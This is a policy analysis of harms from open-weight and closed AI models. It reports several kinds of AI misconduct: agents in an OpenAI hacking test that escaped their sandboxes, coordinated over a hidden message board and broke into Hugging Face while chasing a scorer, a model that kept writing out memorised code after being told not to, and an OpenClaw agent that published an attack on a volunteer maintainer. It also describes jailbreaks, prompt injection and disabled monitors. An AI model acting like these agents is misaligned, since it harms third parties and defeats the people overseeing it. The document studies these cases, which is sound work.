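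There is less evidence about open-weight models. OpenAI's worst-case study in 2025 found that gpt-oss, even after retraining for biology, was less capable than the closed model o3. The Next Web reported that SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind closed models in biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% for Mythos Preview, but those problems involve nothing hazardous.

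CAISI also sent the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it refused more often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so an answer could count as detailed even if it was wrong.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that is newer than any in UK AISI's trends report. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as it is overall, people can probably now download a model at least as helpful as those the non-experts used. It might not be, since a developer can leave biology out of the training data or spend little effort on it.

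None of these results shows what a novice could do in a laboratory with an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed, or how much such a model would help a person with some biology training.

### Why the lag in harm may differ

Test scores can misrepresent how useful a model is to an attacker. Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of them, remembering the original code helped the model spot the changes. When Irregular forbade it to write out remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Z.AI cut off most internet access during its own tests to prevent cheating, but that can't remove what a model has memorised. A high score on well-known programs may therefore exaggerate a model's skill with a company's private software.

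The lag also doesn't account for refusals. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks with its safeguards in place, the model refused none of them, although it had refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. If the newer closed models refuse a criminal's requests, the effective lag for that criminal could be close to zero.

Harm could also begin well before open-weight models catch up, because many attacks don't require the best model. When browser developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. It produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each, and they required only one click from the victim. Software flaws are normally easier to defend against than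 other kinds of misuse because developers can publish a fix, but here the fix helped the attacker.

Other attacks need no new exploit. The security specialist Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that ordinary criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old, because many organisations never install the updates. In September 2026 Sanabria saw good evidence that criminals were using AI to write deceptive emails and copy websites, but no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Open-weight models have been able to write a convincing email for years, so the current lag doesn't affect that kind of crime. For the hardest attacks, harm may come well after models become capable of them, since criminals have little reason to learn new methods while the old ones still pay.

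## What harm has been done with open models so far?

The best-documented harm comes from open image generators, which offenders use to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. There is less evidence about other crimes. Criminals use open language models for fraud and hacking, but there are few public cases in which the model clearly made a difference. In the most serious known intrusions involving AI, criminals and spies used closed models.

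### Sexual images of children

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on a good home computer. Its filter for sexual images was a separate piece of code that anyone could switch off. Hobbyists soon wrote free programs for running the model and set up websites for sharing altered versions.

Many of those versions use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small extra layers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that offenders can train a LoRA to reproduce a particular child's likeness with as few as 20 to 30 pictures and in as little as 15 minutes. The finished file is small and works offline, so offenders can easily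 pass it on.

In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum. Some imitated child actors, young athletes and known victims of abuse. Offenders have also trained LoRAs on photographs of a victim the charity calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Her abuser took the photographs when she was between three and eight years old.

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, an increase of 14%, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose much faster, by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

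| Realistic AI-made abuse material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |

If the totals include all the videos, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586, and videos account for the whole increase. The charity put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, its most extreme class, compared with 43% of the criminal videos it saw that were not made with AI.

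These figures probably understate how much material exists, but nobody knows by how much, and the growth rate is uncertain too. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the count of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts also have to recognise an item as AI-made. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), one sign they use is an obvious mistake in the picture. Better generators make fewer of these mistakes. Offenders also keep models on their own computers and trade them over encrypted networks that the charity can't see.

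The evidence that open models made this possible is much better than the evidence about quantity. The charity calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice". On some dark-web forums, users warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company could trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use such services for this purpose. These offenders reject closed models because of monitoring that open models lack. The charity also reports that many more open video models became available in the year the number of videos jumped. The timing proves little by itself, but it is consistent with what the offenders write.

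### Sexual images of adults

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open image generators added a lot of risk here, and the number of tools has since grown. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models, mostly LoRAs, that imitated identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Downloads don't measure how many images were made, and some of these models had innocent uses, but many were openly labelled as sexual.

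When the victim isn't famous, the usual tool is a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Users don't need their own model or any skill. The European Union has banned these apps from December 2026. In 2024, thousands of such deepfakes circulated in South Korea through Telegram groups organised around more than 200 schools, universities and military units. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that 92% of the victims were teenagers or in their twenties, and that more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

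Cases like this are weaker evidence about open models, because someone who uses an app or a Telegram bot sees only the output, not the model that produced it. The operator may well be running a downloaded generator, which costs nothing to license and has no owner to object, but confirming this would require evidence from the operator's servers.

A closed model can also do this kind of harm on a huge scale. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A popular service with weak safeguards can therefore produce as many images in days as a forum of hobbyists would in years. After public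 outrage, xAI restricted the feature. Developers can't do the same to copies of an image generator that people have already downloaded.

### Fraud and impersonation

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The case shows what AI can do for fraudsters, but the public accounts don't establish which software the criminals used. The same is true of most voice-cloning fraud, because both open models and commercial services can clone a voice, and a recording of a telephone call seldom reveals which was used.

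Researchers have better evidence of opportunities for harm than of harm itself. According to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying internet-accessible computers that run open language models. They found thousands outside the control of any major AI platform. Vicens wrote in the original Reuters story that in hundreds of cases someone had removed the model's guardrails. The researchers warned that criminals could take over such machines and use them to write spam, deceptive emails or disinformation at the owner's expense.

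Open models with their guardrails removed are readily available, but that doesn't show how often criminals use them. Removing guardrails isn't a crime, and security researchers and novelists do it too. Even a proven case of an open model writing a fraudulent email would add little to the argument for restricting such models, since a closed chatbot would write nearly the same email. Fraud using open models is probably common, but fraud would probably be almost as common without them. Very large campaigns might be an exception, because a company would notice one account sending a million similar requests, while a fraudster running a model on a private machine could carry on.

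### Chatbots for criminals

Sellers on criminal forums have offered "uncensored" chatbots since at least the summer of 2023, when one advertised WormGPT. The seller said it was built on the open model GPT-J and charged a monthly subscription. Security researchers used it to write a persuasive email of the kind that tricks an accounts department into paying a fake invoice. The seller closed the service within weeks after it drew press attention.

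Sellers kept using the name WormGPT after the original product was gone. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots advertised under that name. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. The other was a set of instructions added to Grok, which the seller accessed at the time through xAI's paid service. Customers of the second chatbot were buying a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a closed model's refusals.

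Criminal chatbots therefore show that open models are convenient for this trade, but not that the trade depends on them. An open model is more reliable for the seller, because xAI can close an account or block a jailbreak, while nobody can do that to a copy of Mixtral. The buyers may be getting little for their money. Anyone who can follow a short guide can download an uncensored derivative for free, and criminals on these forums have long cheated one another with products that don't work. Advertisements are also weak evidence of how many crimes the customers committed, because they only show what sellers hope to sell.

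### Malware and intrusions

The clearest case of attackers using an open-weight model comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 the country's computer emergency response team reported that someone had emailed government officials a malicious program called LameHug. It linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. LameHug got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whereas most malicious software has its commands built in. The program contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer and copying documents. It sent these to the model over the internet and ran the commands that came back. Google later said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

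LameHug certainly used an open model, because the model's name was in the program. It's much harder to argue that the model mattered, since APT28's programmers are competent and could have written the same commands in a few minutes. The most likely advantage was that antivirus software had no fixed list of commands to recognise. LameHug sent its requests through a Hugging Face service rather than running the model on a private machine, so the host could in principle have noticed and blocked them.

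A second discovery, the following month, was a research prototype that had no victims. The security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known ransomware to run on a language model, in this case the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The model wrote new code for each target computer to search for files and encrypt them. Researchers at New York University had built PromptLock and uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site while testing it. It showed that such an attack was technically feasible less than a month after gpt-oss came out.

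In many real intrusions, attackers mix models. Amazon's security staff reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Another researcher found the attacker's tools on an unprotected server. The tools sent information about victims' networks to both DeepSeek, an open-weight model, and Claude, a closed one. The attacker got in through weak passwords on exposed devices and gave up on better-protected networks. AI let one person attack far more targets than before, but we can't tell from this case what the attacker could have achieved with either model alone.

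These few cases are weak evidence that open-weight models have already made hacking much worse. Most of them also involve models that are now obsolete. Two far more capable models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in August and November 2026. Investigators often need months to work out how an intrusion happened and longer to publish, so the public record is unlikely to contain many cases involving either model yet.

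### What people have done with closed models

The best-known AI intrusions used Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Three months later it disclosed a larger campaign by a group it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group had attacked about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out to be invalid.

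A state's hackers could have downloaded a model and worked in private, but they used a service that an American company monitors, probably because the closed model was better. Open-weight models were further behind in hacking in 2025 than they were by July 2026, and agents that carry out long attacks by themselves need as much ability as they can get. If attackers accept monitoring only because they need the best model, more of them will move to open weights once those are good enough.

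The reported questions about weapons also went to a closed model. In the summer of 2025, "hundreds" of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the authorities. It says it alerts them when a threat is credible.

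That investigation doesn't connect any of the questions with an attack, and some of the people were presumably curious or testing the chatbot. Hundreds of people are also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Still, the number is relevant to the first premise of the argument against unsupervised release, that some people want to do serious harm, for which the early writers had no figures. The investigation also shows that a closed model didn't always refuse such questions. In September 2026 it was revealed that people had also used Claude "in ways that could support" biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

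Terrorists have reportedly used AI to prepare attacks. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram say they began using AI years ago. Pearl mentions a report that members asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack after a lot of practice. Pearl adds that a good book on motocross would probably have helped as much.

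Juelich reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had little trouble getting viable attack plans from all four of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. If popular closed chatbots provide such plans when asked, open models add less risk of these crimes than they appear to.

### Why the record is lopsided

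Closed language models therefore have the worse documented history, but much of that difference arises because the companies running them can see how they are used. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign in detail because every request passed through its computers. If the same group had run an open-weight model on rented chips, the victims might have found traces of a break-in, but nobody else would have had a record of the attackers' conversation with the model.

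Uneven reporting can badly distort a count of misuse cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose closed developers detect and publish half of all serious misuse of their models, while outsiders learn of only one in a hundred cases involving private copies of open models. If there were 100 serious cases with closed models and 500 with open ones, the public record would contain 50 closed cases and 5 open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models were ten times as great a problem, when open models were involved in five times as many cases.

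Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the example doesn't prove that open models are worse. Closed chatbots also have many more users, so we would expect more crimes involving them for that reason alone. The record for closed models has gaps too, because companies decide what to publish. The public learned of the ChatGPT questions about a year later, from sources that included current and former employees. The bias also doesn't apply to every use of an open model. A hosting company can log the use of an open-weight model just as OpenAI logs the use of ChatGPT, so the important distinction is between models run as a service and models run on a private machine.

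The evidence about open models comes mostly from accidents and by-products. LameHug's developers left the model's name in their code, and the firewall attacker left a server unprotected. Abuse imagery is easier to study because offenders share it, discuss how they made it, and sometimes leave data in the file that identifies the model and the LoRA, though careful offenders remove it. Fraudulent emails and stolen passwords contain no such data. This may partly explain why images are the clearest case, although offenders' stated preference for open models is evidence in its own right.

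### Has an open model contributed to mass killing?

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty event to an open model. The visibility problem is less serious here, because a massacre would be noticed even if the conversation that helped to plan it wasn't. Investigators would also usually seize the attackers' computers and could find a model on them, though they could miss one that the attackers had deleted or rented. No biological or chemical attack on that scale has a known AI connection, which is decent evidence that open models haven't yet led to one, but weaker evidence about next year's models.

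In October 2026 Stephen Casper, who also led the study of open-weight safeguards, published a paper with Juelich and others on how the first such attack might happen. They count a terrorist attack as a major event if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) treats the first major event as still to come, although the Delhi explosion had happened almost a year earlier.

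The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur. Making the predictions beforehand is useful because almost everyone interprets a disaster as confirming what they already believed about openness.

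Casper told Pazzanese that the harm would probably come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. Casper also said the model would probably be either an open-weight one or a closed one that is "poorly safeguarded".

The second forecast directly concerns open models, but it would do little to settle the argument about them. It comes true whether the attackers download a model or bypass the safeguards on a careless company's chatbot, and fails if they use a well-protected closed model. After an attack, though, few people would describe the model used as well protected. For a sharper test, the forecaster would have to state beforehand how likely each route is and what counts as good protection. Someone would then have to find out which model was used, which may be impossible if the attackers ran it on their own machine and destroyed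 the disk.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the less dramatic prediction that extremists will adopt AI as it becomes part of ordinary software, mainly for propaganda and recruitment, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This is closer to what former Boko Haram members describe. Such harm would also be hard to count, since no single translated video or redesigned motorcycle causes anywhere near fifty deaths.

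## Are closed and supervised developers safer, and what does openness give?

Institutional oversight doesn't reliably prevent harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, even though OpenAI keeps its best models closed and employs many safety researchers. Accidents in unsupervised projects have been smaller so far. But OpenAI could shut its agents down and California could sue it, while someone harmed by an anonymous hobbyist's agent may never learn who was responsible.

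### Agents that anyone can run

In March 2023 the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, free software that let an OpenAI model split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them by itself. Within weeks an anonymous user set up a copy called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but made no progress toward that goal.

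A reviewer would have found little wrong with AutoGPT, because the malice in ChaosGPT came entirely from one user's instructions. The model was also closed and ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have cut the user off. ChaosGPT is decent evidence that somebody will give an agent the worst goal they can think of, if only as a joke. But it shows little about the danger, because the models of 2023 were far too weak to pursue such a goal.

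Agents have since become much more useful. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw, under another name, in November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can read email, manage a calendar and run programs. The user connects it to a model, either a closed one such as Claude or an open-weight one such as DeepSeek's.

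OpenClaw needs broad access to be useful, so a mistake in setting it up can expose everything it can reach. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and give the agents orders. Add-ons are another source of risk. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit that found security flaws in about 26% of community-contributed agent add-ons.

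In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports about OpenClaw's security. They concluded that the same kind of failure recurred wherever the agent trusted something it shouldn't have, such as instructions hidden in an email, so the problems weren't isolated bugs. People who post about a problem aren't a random sample of users, so we can't use the study to estimate how often OpenClaw goes wrong.

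Review would have caught much of this, and in a sense it did, since the code is public and outsiders found serious flaws within months. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. But none of these critics could stop a release. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, was easier to install but still left the sandbox off by default. (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can damage.) The Chinese government did have authority, and in March it restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. This protected some users but didn't change the software.

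### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a minor improvement to its code. Willison (2026) notes that the maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning it was intended for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the submission because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code, as he explains in a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then researched him and published an angry article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

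The agent's operator came forward six days later but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the article or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

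The agent had a configuration file with instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

Nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the article without instructions or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he found from the agent's GitHub activity that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. That makes a human author unlikely, but the operator could still have sent the agent a message during those hours.

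A person reading the article before publication could have stopped it. Reviewing OpenClaw before its release probably wouldn't have, since no examiner can foresee what every owner will write in a configuration file. Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, as intended, but didn't protect the volunteer who enforced it.

The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, but Shambaugh doesn't know who that is. Esteban Ponce de León, a disinformation researcher quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), describes a "deniability shield" that lets people set an agent up to do something and then blame the agent. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and the owners liable. He also warns that the large companies' safety filters can't help when a model runs on somebody's own computer. That's true, but this operator was using several companies' models, and whatever filters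 those companies had didn't stop the article.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has far more oversight than a hobbyist. A board committee, chaired since 2024 by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety and security, and staff review models before release.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was a research model it never meant to release, and another was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI put the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the open internet, and it turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

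The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using credentials that users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

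OpenAI invited two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

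The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, not to do harm. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be attacked through the required flaw. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text anyway, but in their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

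Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack joined in.

### Why OpenAI's oversight failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating that nobody notices. OpenAI found that complex attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had also trained this model to persist and collaborate. The agents then picked up goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

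OpenAI had also run the test without its best safeguards, which are the built-in instructions, filters and automatic reviews of risky actions that customers get with its models. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. It believes the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. By then it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the July version might have done worse.

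Staff missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Security staff repaired it but didn't realise the agents' messages were significant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

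OpenAI had people who could have stopped the tests, and some of them saw warning signs. A review before release wouldn't have helped, because the damage happened during testing and OpenAI never planned to release the model. Outsiders couldn't have objected either, since they didn't know the model existed, which is roughly what Pistono and Yampolskiy had warned about closed projects. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

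Keeping the model closed did help afterwards. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model, and it moved the weights into restricted storage. It couldn't have stopped all use if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. On the other hand, few hobbyists could have had this accident, because it involved tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched at once.

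### California's lawsuit

Public authorities stepped in only after the break-in. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Steve Marshall announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". The accusation is too strong, because staff responded to alerts, but it describes the tests themselves fairly well.

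California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

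According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents, and the public record of closed developers' failures is even less complete than it looks.

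Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, two defendants would owe about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, which would make the penalty enormous for a company with as many users as OpenAI. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could then enforce safeguards that OpenAI now adopts or drops as it likes.

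### What outsiders can do with the weights

Wijk and colleagues got unusually good access for the industry, including more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, but they still depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the dates, could redact non-public information from their report, and agreed with them to leave out how well its safeguards worked. They spent six days on site and couldn't run the main model. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the records, although it had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

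METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Published weights would let anyone run the models without permission, but investigators would still need the company's help with everything else.

This kind of checking already happens with open-weight models. The British and American institutes, Anthropic and Irregular have each tested Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and neither developer could have stopped them by closing an account.

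Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. For example, Rosati and colleagues' challenge to data filtering depended on altering the weights that O'Brien and colleagues had published, which can't be done through a chat interface.

Open weights also help researchers find flaws in closed models. In 2023 a team that included Kolter used open-weight models to compute strings of near-nonsense that got past the models' refusals. Many of the strings also worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both attackers and closed developers learned about a weakness that the developers might otherwise have missed.

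Open-weight models a few months behind closed ones can now carry out long hacking operations by themselves, so researchers can use them to study some of the behaviour that worries them most. Open models are still weaker than the closed models that most need study, but this is less of an objection to relying on them for research than it was when the gap was larger. Researchers still can't study a model like the one behind the July attack, which no outsider could run.

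### Privacy and competition

The privacy of a downloaded model is useful to hospitals, banks and victims of break-ins who have to analyse stolen passwords. It also protects criminals, and there's no obvious way to give it only to legitimate users.

Openness also lets customers switch hosts if they dislike the price, because several companies can host the same open-weight model. Open-weight models were cheaper than closed ones in UK AISI's hacking tests. That doesn't prove that openness lowers prices, because the models differ in size and ability, and a company may sell below cost to win customers.

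Open scaffolding also helps competitors. Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models, and Tencent and Z.AI announced services based on it. Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May the company was testing a product built on it.

More competition isn't always good for safety, as Bostrom warned. It gives customers lower prices straight away, but a release rushed to beat rivals might hurt people who never bought anything.

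### How an open model helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is a good example of defensive use. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

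Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." He argued that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. His company earns its money from open models, so one would expect him to say this, but the blocked requests are a concrete problem.

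The example has limits. GLM-5.2 helped staff understand the attack, but Hugging Face doesn't say whether the model also helped detect it. Closed developers could offer verified security teams less restricted versions of their models. But Hugging Face would have had to arrange access before the attack, and it would still have had to send its stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

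The attack came from closed models running with reduced safeguards inside the company that had made them, although Hugging Face guessed in its account that it came from either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. A ban on open weights wouldn't have prevented this attack, and it would have taken away GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate it. But open weights could easily help the attackers in another case, since GLM-5.2 is equally available to criminals and rarely refuses to write exploits.

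### Does restriction concentrate power?

If only a few companies may hold the weights of capable models, those companies decide who can use the models and for what, and they can cut anyone off. A government can also pressure a few companies much more easily than it can pressure everyone with a copy. Hugging Face experienced this dependence on a small scale when other companies' filters limited what it could do during an emergency.

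Musk and Altman made a similar argument when they founded OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg made it for Meta's Llama models in 2024, when he wrote that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, which is the kind of reversal Bostrom had warned about.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at an electronics shop. The comparison is fair if a single copy in the wrong hands could kill millions, because one irresponsible owner could do more harm than a thousand responsible owners could offset. It fits hacking much less well, because each additional defender can find and repair flaws. Much of the disagreement about power is therefore about which harms to expect.

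Some critics of the large companies doubt that open weights spread power much. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and two co-authors argued in 2024 that openness alone doesn't break up the concentration of power in AI, because a few companies still control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers.

Computing power is the easiest of these to quantify. Running one copy of the full GLM-5.3 takes nineteen chips, which would cost a university department about $670,000 a year at $4 an hour each. With the same weights, a company that has 100,000 such chips could run more than 5,000 copies, which would give it far more power than the department.

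The number of copies matters because agents can work together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July attack reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. If that holds for useful work too, a rich company gains more from a published model than a small company does because it can run more copies, and the gap widens as agents get better at collaborating.

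With open weights, a small organisation can still inspect and alter its copy of a model, keep its data private, and go on using the model after the developer loses interest or a government objects. Hugging Face didn't need to match OpenAI's computing power to investigate the break-in; it only needed one model that nobody could switch off. But somebody has to train the next model, and only a handful of companies can afford to train one and are willing to give it away.

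## What can a developer do between full release and none?

The few companies that can afford to train a leading model have options between full release and none. They can sell access, let selected researchers study the model, send the weights to people they trust, or publish the weights with conditions attached. A developer loses most of its control once the weights leave its computers, even if it chose the recipients carefully.

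### The range of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of AI systems into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it is a schedule for moving between levels. The paper also treats who gets access as a separate question, since a developer can restrict either a hosted or a downloadable model to approved users. The table below rearranges the levels accordingly.

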